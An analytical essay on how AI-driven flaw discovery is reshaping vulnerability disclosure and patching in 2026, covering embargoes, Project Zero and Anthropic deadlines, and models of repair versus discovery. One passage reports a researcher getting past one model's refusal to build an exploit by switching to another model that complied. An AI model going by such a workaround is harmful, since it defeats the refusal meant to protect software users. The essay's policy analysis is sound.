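Maintainers normally work on a reported flaw under embargo, an agreement to keep it secret until a set date. In May 2026 Torvalds proposed that the Linux kernel drop embargoes for flaws found with ordinary AI tools, since a bug that anyone can find that way "IS NOT SECRET". Willy Tarreau, who helps run the kernel's private security list, mostly agreed. The list had been getting up to three reports of the same flaw within two days. But in *Documentation*, a message to the kernel's developers, Tarreau (2026) wanted an exception for finders who had worked hard with their tools, because skill and luck still greatly affect what those tools find. The exception would be difficult to apply because nearly all reporters believed they had done something exceptional.

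The Linux kernel project adopted the stricter rule. Its documentation now requires people to report AI-found bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*.

Developers of other software had the same argument on a public security mailing list. One participant defended embargoes, saying that publicity puts maintainers under time pressure and helps attackers. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, answered that secrecy also has drawbacks, which can delay the fix. If an honest researcher finds the same flaw, the maintainers get a duplicate report, but if an attacker finds it, the attack comes while they are still keeping the flaw secret. Bachmeyer suggested that maintainers could treat duplicate reports as a signal to abandon the embargo and hurry.

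That seems right for a flaw that developers can fix in a day, but it is much less convincing for one that takes months, as two flaws in PHP showed in October. A large share of websites use PHP, and the flaws could let a stranger take over a server that runs it. A researcher at the security firm Calif reported the more serious one on 11 August, and OpenAI reported the same underlying mistake that day. Wiz, another security firm, found it with the help of AI models eight days later, according to a timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces. Developers needed until 21 October, 71 days after the first report, to fix it without breaking the many extensions other people have written for PHP.

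The flaws stayed secret until 20 October, two days before the planned release, when their catalogue numbers began to circulate online. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake. Then, according to the PHP Foundation, Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the fix in advance, released it before everyone else. Attackers could study Chainguard's copy while other users had no fix to install. PHP brought its own release forward by a day.

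Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fixes came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). That was before the visible leak, so somebody had either heard about the flaws privately or found them independently. Although the embargo leaked, it was probably still worth having, because publishing in August would have revealed the flaws to every attacker when nobody had a safe fix.

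The flaw's earlier history is a better argument against secrecy. A PHP developer found the first signs of it in 2024, but the security team, which decided by consensus, couldn't choose between several imperfect repairs, and work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this "a structural failure". During that time, no outside finder had set a deadline, and nobody had shown how to turn the mistake into an attack. Calif and OpenAI reported the flaw on 11 August, and fixing it became the Foundation's top security priority that day, so the outside report sped up the fix.

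### After the fix is visible

In open-source projects, a fix usually appears in public code before most users can install it. Attackers could always work out the flaw from the fix, but this used to take skill and time. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, shared a fix for discussion. Within about ten minutes, a website was receiving probes for the type of flaw the fix repaired. Automated scanners constantly probe for such flaws, so the timing could be a coincidence.

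Madhavapeddy's second observation, which is harder to dismiss, is that AI agents given only a rough idea of the flaw could find a way to exploit it before the public fix was available. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes the conclusion that open-source projects will have to change how they respond to flaws. The experiment also shows a limit of restricted access. Claude Fable refused the task, so Madhavapeddy switched to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that model did it.

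A project can shorten the dangerous period in two ways. It can prepare the fix in private and publish it together with the finished release, as PHP intended, but then more people have to keep the secret for longer. Or it can work in public and release as soon as the fix is ready, which gives up the convenience of grouped release dates. The second option suits small fixes to software that updates itself. When customers have to test an update before installing it, neither option does much to shorten that testing, which is the delay that matters most.

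### Shorter deadlines

In November 2026, two of the best-known finders of software flaws changed their disclosure rules. Project Zero, the Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, announced its new policy on the 13th. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) argues that attackers can now read a fix almost at once, so withholding details afterwards creates "a false sense of secrecy". Anthropic followed on the 16th with a policy that still has it wait after a fix before publishing details, but for less time than before.

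| Finder and date | Time to fix before publication | Wait after an earlier fix | If attackers already use the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reports made before 1 January 2027 | 90 days | About 45 days | 7 days |
| Anthropic, later reports of high or critical flaws | 30 days | 30 days | 7 days |
| Anthropic, later reports of other flaws | 45 days | 30 days | 7 days |
| Project Zero, from 13 November 2026 | 90 days | None of its own | 7 days |
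| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 days | None of its own | 7 days |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 days | None of its own | 7 days |
| Linux kernel, bugs found with AI | None, reported in public | None | Not separate |

Project Zero now publishes a flaw's details a fixed number of days after reporting it, currently 90, whether or not a fix exists. Under its old rules, described in *90+30 policy*, it published 30 days after any fix that met the deadline. If a fix came on day 83, users used to have until day 113 to install it before the details were published, and now they have until day 90. If a fix came on day 47, the details used to be published on day 77, and now they stay secret until day 90. The 60-day deadline will also keep details secret for longer than the old rules did when a fix comes in the first 30 days. Only the 30-day deadline will lead to earlier publication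 no matter when the fix arrives.

Project Zero has dropped its 14-day grace period, partly to keep its policy simple, because it no longer has time to negotiate with each vendor about whether a flaw counts as fixed. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. It still allows rare exceptions, mainly for hardware.

Anthropic's policy allows more discretion. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic will negotiate a timeline for software that is especially hard to update, such as systems that run critical infrastructure. Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator if a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, down from 30. The new deadlines don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner.

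VulnCheck complained that Anthropic had promised, in the previous version of its policy, both to share details as soon as a fix came out and to wait 45 days before publishing them in full. The new version retains both promises but shortens the wait to 30 days. They are compatible if the first means a short notice and the second a technical account, but the policy doesn't make this clear. Anthropic also admits that it had not published some serious flaws that were past the old 90-day deadline. It is giving the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days and will start publishing the reports in January.

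A shorter deadline doesn't increase anyone's capacity. The table shows how often the ten-a-week team would miss each deadline in the long run under the M/M/1 model, assuming the team fixes flaws in the order they arrive.

| Reports a week | Still unfixed after 90 days | After 60 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Almost none | Almost none | 0.02% |
| 9.5 | 0.2% | 1.4% | 12% |
| 9.9 | 28% | 42% | 65% |

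Shorter disclosure deadlines would hardly affect a team with some spare capacity, but a team close to its limit would go from missing few deadlines to missing many. Each time a team misses a deadline, attackers get the details of a flaw before anyone can patch it. PHP's fix would have met a 90-day deadline but missed one of 60 or 30 days.

Vendors raised similar objections when Project Zero consulted them. They feared that a sudden change would expose users, and that engineers would fix flaws with a deadline before more dangerous flaws that had none. Some vendors might also decide that they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. Silvanovich gives these concerns as the reason for phasing in the cuts over more than a year. This approach relies on vendors using that time to speed up their repairs. Google and Microsoft can probably do so, but a volunteer who already spends every evening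 on reports has little room to work faster. Anthropic offers such maintainers suggested patches and free access to its tools, which should help with writing fixes more than with checking them.

### Who decides, and who has to wait

The finder makes most of these decisions. Anthropic chose the partners who got Mythos Preview and decides when to release each finding from its queue. Project Zero asked vendors for their views and then set the deadlines itself. Maintainers can ask for a slower pace or, like curl, refuse reports for a while. The people who run the software usually have no say because they don't know the flaw exists.

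Glasswing's partners could search their own systems months before anyone else, but at first had to keep their findings within the programme. In May, Anthropic began letting them share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, subject to the usual rules of responsible disclosure (Quartz, 2026). The Next Web reported in *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* that financial regulators had privately pressed for this change because the programme excluded most bank supervisors.

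Organisations outside the programme still gained something, since many of them use software that the partners make and repair. They gained much less for programs they had written themselves or bought from a small supplier. They also could not prepare for flaws that others had already found.

In a trial that Willis (2025) announced, Google publicly names the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, and gives the date the deadline expires, but withholds the details. Companies that use the product can then arrange for somebody to be available to install the fix. Attackers can also use the notice to decide where to look. Madhavapeddy's experiment suggests that AI agents need little more information to find a flaw, although the name of a large product narrows the search far less than a rumour about one particular flaw does.

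Early access to fixes creates a similar divide. PHP gave its fix to distributors in advance so that all their users could update on the same day, while Chainguard's early release protected its own customers but left everyone else less safe. No fix was scheduled for very old installations. Greig cites a count of at least 758,000 internet addresses running versions of PHP that no longer get updates. Until the owners of these installations could upgrade or take their sites offline, they were protected mainly by the flaw staying secret.

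## Does repair capacity, rather than discovery, decide who gains?

Several writers argued in 2026 that AI had moved the contest between attackers and defenders from finding flaws to repairing them. Faghani writes that once people find flaws faster than organisations can fix them, repair capacity limits security instead of search. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) expect scarce effort to move towards reviewing and releasing fixes. The idea is hard to test in this form because defenders need both discovery and repair. A testable version is that, while AI capability is rising quickly, spending a little more on repair prevents more harm than spending the same extra amount on finding flaws.

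Repair here means checking reports and writing, testing and installing fixes, with any tools that speed up this work. It doesn't include replacing a device or limiting the damage after a break-in. If every measure against a known flaw counted as repair, the claim that repair capacity decides who gains would be true almost by definition.

Nobody seems to have made this comparison directly. Faghani's simulation can't settle it because only known flaws add to the risk in that model, so extra discovery can only make things worse. In reality, attackers may find flaws that defenders haven't. The claim that repair capacity decides who gains therefore has to rest on four premises: that defenders learn of flaws faster than they repair them, that attackers can use the flaws still waiting, that repair grows more slowly than discovery, and that defenders can't pick out the few dangerous flaws and let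 the rest wait.

### Is there a backlog that attackers can use?

Open-source maintainers do appear to have a backlog, with 629 known fixes for Anthropic's 5,087 reports. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best evidence against a general backlog. It compares 13 large US firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms barred from using it. In the six months after the April launch, the firms with access published about 120% more flaws relative to the Chinese firms. A second comparison, with 26 large non-Chinese firms, ended in May and found a less certain increase of about 40%.

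If these firms had reached the limit of their repair capacity, flaws reported by outside researchers should have taken longer to fix. Mosk checked this with flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes such reports to software makers. Before the launch, the firms typically took about 110 days to fix one. Afterwards they were about 28% faster relative to other non-Chinese makers. The improvement could be chance, but the estimate makes a slowdown of more than 13% unlikely.

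The result is weaker than it looks. The Zero Day Initiative publishes a flaw after the maker has shipped a fix, so the data leave out the slowest reports, those still unfixed in late October. A second measure, the share of reports fixed within 90 days, has a margin of error of about ±42 percentage points, so it can't rule out a large slowdown.

Mosk also accepts that flaws may be piling up where outsiders can't see them. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 high- and critical-severity flaws within a month, while the 13 firms published only about 470 more flaws a month than before. At that pace, publishing 10,000 would take 21 months. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's figure covers about 50 partners, but it suggests that even rich companies have a private backlog.

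A private backlog is dangerous only if an attacker finds the same flaws and can exploit them. Pesoli and colleagues stress that turning an input that crashes a program into a reliable exploit takes much more work, and that attackers can use stolen passwords or deceptive emails instead. They cite 2025 reports in which Verizon traced 20% of breaches to exploited flaws, and Mandiant traced 33% of intrusions with a known starting point to them. In Verizon's 2026 report, exploits were the most common way in, but many attackers still use other routes. Attacks by those routes limit how much harm either repair or discovery can prevent, so they don't suggest that one matters more than the other.

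The number of exploited flaws did not change in Mosk's figures, so they don't show that discovery alone did much good. The share of the 13 firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication, initially 1.4%, fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the rise in publications could explain this. If a firm publishes 120% more flaws and attackers exploit as many as before, the share falls by 55%. In another of Mosk's estimates, which gives more weight to the firms with the most flaws, publications roughly tripled, and that alone would cut the share by two thirds.

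Publishing more flaws therefore did not bring more attacks on these firms' products. It is unclear whether finding the flaws prevented any attacks. It may have, since attackers' tools were also improving and the number of exploited flaws might otherwise have risen.

Attackers don't have to rediscover a flaw once its fix is public. Google's finding that attacks on n-days grew much faster than attacks on zero-days is the best support for the idea that attackers use the backlog. But this finding is more about fixes that people have not installed than about reports that maintainers have not handled.

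### Can repair catch up, or sorting make up for it?

Repair capacity has grown quickly at some companies. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had more than five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft and Google also multiplied their output. The case for expecting repair to lag is mainly about costs. Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of a fix that maintainers accept like this:

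cost per accepted fix = (C<sub>G</sub> + C<sub>V</sub> + C<sub>R</sub> + C<sub>T</sub>) / (N × π)

C<sub>G</sub> is the cost of generating N suspected flaws, C<sub>V</sub> of checking them, C<sub>R</sub> of preparing patches and tests, and C<sub>T</sub> of reviewing and shipping the fixes. π is the share of suspected flaws that are real.

Cheaper discovery hardly lowers the cost of a fix when most of that cost is people's time. Suppose an AI search produces 1,000 suspected flaws for $10,000. Checking each takes an hour at $100, and 400 are real. Each real flaw then needs five hours to prepare a fix and five to review and release it, at the same rate. The total is $510,000, or $1,275 per fix. If the search were free, each fix would still cost $1,250. If the search still cost $10,000 but review and release took half as long, each fix would cost $1,025.

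This tally counts only the resources required and doesn't show which fixes prevent harm. AI can also reduce the other items in the tally. If automatic checks became good enough for maintainers to trust, review would no longer limit repair, and this premise would fail.

A more awkward objection is that an organisation would need very little repair capacity if it fixed only the flaws attackers use, which are about 1% of those published. This doesn't help maintainers, because the reports they receive are still private. Organisations that install fixes do have good lists to work from, but they are slow to fix even the few flaws on CISA's list.

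That slowness suggests that repair matters, but not that the number of fixes an organisation can make matters, since the typical organisation has only one or two listed flaws a month to patch. Doubling a factory's patching staff won't bring its next scheduled stop forward, but spare equipment might help by letting it patch one machine while another runs. For a typical organisation, the claim that repair capacity decides who gains is much more plausible if the extra money goes towards patching the slowest machines sooner instead of making more fixes per week.

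### If every flaw found were a flaw fixed

An influential theory from before the surge predicts that defenders will eventually win by finding enough flaws. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when attackers and defenders increase their investment in the same proportion. In their example, a wall along half of a country's border achieves little because the attacker goes round it, while a complete wall achieves far more than twice as much. Investment by both sides can therefore help the attacker while gaps remain and the defender once they have closed.

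They apply the same reasoning to software. An attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that defenders have not found. If a program has N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders find D, then

expected zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

where neither A nor D can exceed N. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that each unit of effort finds the same number of flaws until none are left. The formula also treats a flaw as harmless as soon as a defender finds it, so repair is instant and free.

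Suppose a program has 100 flaws and both sides find equally many. In the last column, defenders can repair only 30 flaws, which they choose at random from those they have found.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable by attackers if defenders repair every find | Usable by attackers if defenders can repair only 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 16 |
| 50 | 25 | 35 |
| 80 | 16 | 56 |
| 100 | 0 | 70 |

In the original model, attackers gain most when each side finds half the flaws, and their gains then fall to zero as both sides find more. With limited repair, that decline never happens. Garfinkel and Dafoe also ask how many flaws attackers must find to expect one that they can use. That number rises from two when defenders have found 50 of the 100 flaws to 100 when they have found 99. If defenders can repair only 30, the number never rises above 1.4.

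Garfinkel and Dafoe expected missile defence to have no turning point either. Some interceptors always miss, and a ship probably can't put enough of them in the air to stop every missile, so more missiles on both sides mean more hits. A fixed limit on repairs has a similar effect in software.

In the modified model, when defenders have found fewer than 30 flaws, the next discovery helps them and extra repair capacity would sit idle. Beyond 30, the next discovery helps only if it leads them to repair a more dangerous flaw, while each additional repair removes A/N of a usable flaw on average. That is half a flaw if attackers have found 50 flaws and a twentieth if they have found five. The lower figure is close to Rescorla's old argument that fixing flaws hardly matters because attackers rarely know the same ones, which becomes weaker as attackers' tools improve.

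Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may overlap more than humans do in the flaws they find, and show that this would favour defenders. It would also make repair more important. If both sides find the same 50 flaws and defenders repair 30, attackers can still use the other 20, even though defenders know about them. Each additional repair would then leave attackers with one fewer usable flaw, but finding another flaw would not reduce the number they can use.

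The evidence from 2026 fits the limited-repair column for many open-source projects, since most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them had no known fix. A firm that fixes everything it finds belongs in the middle column. Even there, defenders win in the long run only if they find the large majority of flaws, and find them faster than programmers add new ones. Nobody has yet shown that for a major program, and whether Firefox is running out of flaws is still disputed.

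### If a flood of flaws never slowed repair

Lohn and Jackson's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), includes repair time and models discovery and patching separately. Their technical companion paper (2022) gives the equations.

In the discovery model, a search finds C × t<sup>−α</sup> flaws per week after t weeks, where C sets the starting rate and α sets how quickly the rate falls. α is about 3 for simple fuzzing and about 0.4 for a crowd of people hunting flaws for rewards. With the paper's values, the fuzzer finds about 43 flaws in total, nearly all within ten weeks, while the crowd finds about 97 in a year and more than 400 in ten years.

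Lohn and Jackson conclude that faster search helps defenders, who can remove flaws before releasing the software. They worry more about what they call creative search, which keeps finding new kinds of flaws for years and may give attackers more to exploit and defenders more to fix. The AI tools of 2026 look creative in this sense. Mosk found that flaws no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, increased about as much as the others. Whether this increase does harm depends on how fast people fix the flaws, which the discovery model leaves out.

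The patching model multiplies the share of systems that are still unpatched by the chance that an exploit exists. About 80% of flaws had a patch on the day they became public. For those, the equations give

exploitable share after t days = e<sup>−t/144</sup> × 0.135 × t<sup>0.349</sup> × e<sup>−0.00079t</sup>

The first term is the unpatched share, which halves every 100 days, and the rest is the chance of an exploit. On day 100, attackers can exploit about 31% of systems. If people installed patches five times as fast, the figure would be about 2%.

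When a flaw becomes public before a patch exists, the share of systems that attackers can exploit peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year. Lohn and Jackson estimate that writing patches instantly would lower that peak by about 13%, while installing them five times as fast would lower it by about 25%. If AI could write both exploits and patches instantly, about 30% more systems would be exposed on day 100 than in 2022, because people would still be slow to install the patches.

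This strongly supports the part of the claim about installation. But the model's delays don't depend on how many flaws arrive, so if there were ten times as many patches to write, each would still be written just as quickly. That assumption is reasonable for laptops that update themselves but wrong for a volunteer who already has a backlog of reports.

Slow installation is still a problem in 2026, as Lohn and Jackson predicted. Their low estimate of the value of faster patch writing now looks less sound, because it depends on developers writing patches quickly. In their data, about 80% of the flaws that had no patch when they became public got one within two months. But most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by May still had no known fix in November, and the shorter disclosure deadlines that start in 2027 may make more flaws public before anyone has repaired them. Cosandal and colleagues,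 who model both a queue and a search, find that discovery and repair must both outpace the growth in attackers, so either one can decide who gains.

### Three hard cases

A cloud service runs on its operator's own computers, so the operator can fix a flaw for every customer at once. Suppose a flaw goes unnoticed for 200 days and the operator repairs it six hours after finding it. Finding such flaws twice as fast would remove 100 days of exposure, while repairing them twice as fast would remove three hours. This operator should spend its next dollar on discovery, so the claim that repair capacity decides who gains is false in its case.

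Repair capacity, rather than discovery, decides who gains unless the operator has enough capacity to fix flaws quickly. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. A team that could fix 20 a day would need 100 days to fix them all, and until then searching harder would mostly make the backlog longer.

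Repair capacity has almost no effect on who gains when a device has been abandoned, such as an old router whose maker has closed, because nobody will write the fix. Lohn and Jackson acknowledge that some systems may never be patched, but their curve leaves only about one system in 2,000 unpatched after three years, so their results barely account for such devices.

Finding more flaws doesn't help the router's owner much either, and publishing them can help attackers. The owner has to replace the device, disconnect it or put something in front of it that blocks attacks. Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on any one patch arriving in time, including stricter default settings and a second login step. These are worth having here too, although an old router may not support them.

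In the third case, an attacker has found a flaw and told nobody. Extra programmers can't repair it, because defenders don't know it exists. Pesoli and colleagues note that zero-days can survive for years. Defenders have to find the flaw themselves or notice an attack, so discovery matters far more here than repair capacity.

Defenders can't search for the attacker's particular flaw, however. If a program has 1,000 equally hidden flaws and defenders find 300, they have a 30% chance of having found the attacker's. They also won't know which of the 300 it is, so it may wait in the queue with the rest. Once an attack reveals the flaw, repair speed matters immediately. Mosk cites research by Jibunoh and colleagues in which flaws stayed unpatched for a median of nine days, and an average of 34, after somebody detected an attack.

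VulnCheck's count for the first half of 2026 gives a rough idea of how common secret flaws are. Of 495 newly exploited flaws, 23% were first attacked on or before the day they were published, 47% within the following year and 30% later. Secret flaws can only be in the 23%, which also includes some that maintainers knew about but had not yet fixed. Installing fixes faster could have helped most with the 47%. But the count leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, which are more likely to involve secret flaws. It also counts flaws rather than victims, so a zero-day used against thousands of companies counts the same as an n-day used against one.

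### The transition and the long run

The claim is about a transition in which searchers go through decades of old code within a few years. After that, most of the flaws left to find should be in new code, which developers can search before anyone installs it. Fixing a flaw at that stage usually means changing some lines and rerunning the tests, and it doesn't require a public warning or a server restart.

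In the earlier example, programmers added 400 flaws a month and maintainers could fix 125, so the backlog grew without end. If developers caught three quarters of the new flaws before release, only 100 a month would reach users, and the maintainers could keep up. Without this better discovery, they would need more than three times the repair capacity. Developers can start catching flaws before release now, so even during the transition, the claim that repair capacity decides who gains is much stronger for searches of old code than for searches of new code.

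Several writers expect defenders to win for this reason. Anthropic thinks models like Mythos will let developers catch bugs before release, but that the period of rapid discovery and slow patching brings new risks. Timothée Chauvin's *Vulnerabilities and exploits* also favours defence in the long run, but expects slow updates and old systems to leave people acutely vulnerable for a while. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* (2026) predicts short-term opportunities for attackers and a long-term advantage for defenders.

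However, *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that AI may help attackers more than defenders. Defenders have to protect everything they run against attackers who need only one way in, and the most capable models are becoming expensive to use. In 2026, Anthropic partly addressed the cost problem by giving selected defenders early access and free usage. That help went mainly to large companies and important open-source projects, though, and a small hospital with its own software got much less from it.

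The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects attackers to gain in the near term, partly because AI can compress their work into fewer steps. It also says that changes in the balance between attackers and defenders are hard to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* doesn't predict a winner and says that the outcome depends partly on who gets access to models, which research gets funded and which standards the developers follow.

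Most of the pessimistic forecasts are about the next few years and most of the optimistic ones are about what comes later, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. They disagree mainly about whether the later period will arrive. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, says this depends on how plentiful flaws are and whether AI can find the subtle ones. If AI-written code adds flaws as fast as developers and maintainers can remove them, the transition could last indefinitely.

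### The average defender and the weakest

The weakest organisations may not get safer even if the average one does. Suppose that 90 organisations install a fix after five days and ten install it after 100 days. If an exploit takes ten days to appear, the 90 are never exposed and the other ten are exposed for 90 days each. If AI cuts the time to an exploit to three days, the 90 are exposed for two days each and the other ten for 97.

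| What the organisations do | Exposure of the fast 90 | Exposure of the slow ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 180 organisation-days | 970 organisation-days |
| The fast 90 patch twice as fast | 0 | 970 |
| The slow ten patch twice as fast | 180 | 470 |

Speeding up the ten slow organisations prevents nearly three times as much exposure as speeding up the other 90. It may also cost more per organisation, because the slow ones often have old software and few security staff. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about organisations like these, which it calls trailing-edge. When defenders find another flaw, these organisations can even be worse off for a time, because the published fix helps attackers months before the organisations install it.

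The surge may also be moving towards software makers with weaker tools. Mosk followed outside researchers who had worked only on the code of the firms with early access. After the launch, these researchers reported 57% fewer flaws in those firms' products and about two and a half times as many in other makers' products. More of the other makers' flaws will now be found, and those makers will have to fix them with whatever staff they have.

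Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026) calls for giving critical infrastructure operators AI tools and direct help. It cites a joint statement of 22 June in which the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told company boards to act within months. A small water company can't do much with that advice if it has one technician and a control system it can't switch off. It could move its email and billing to a cloud service that the provider patches, which would leave the technician more time for the control system.
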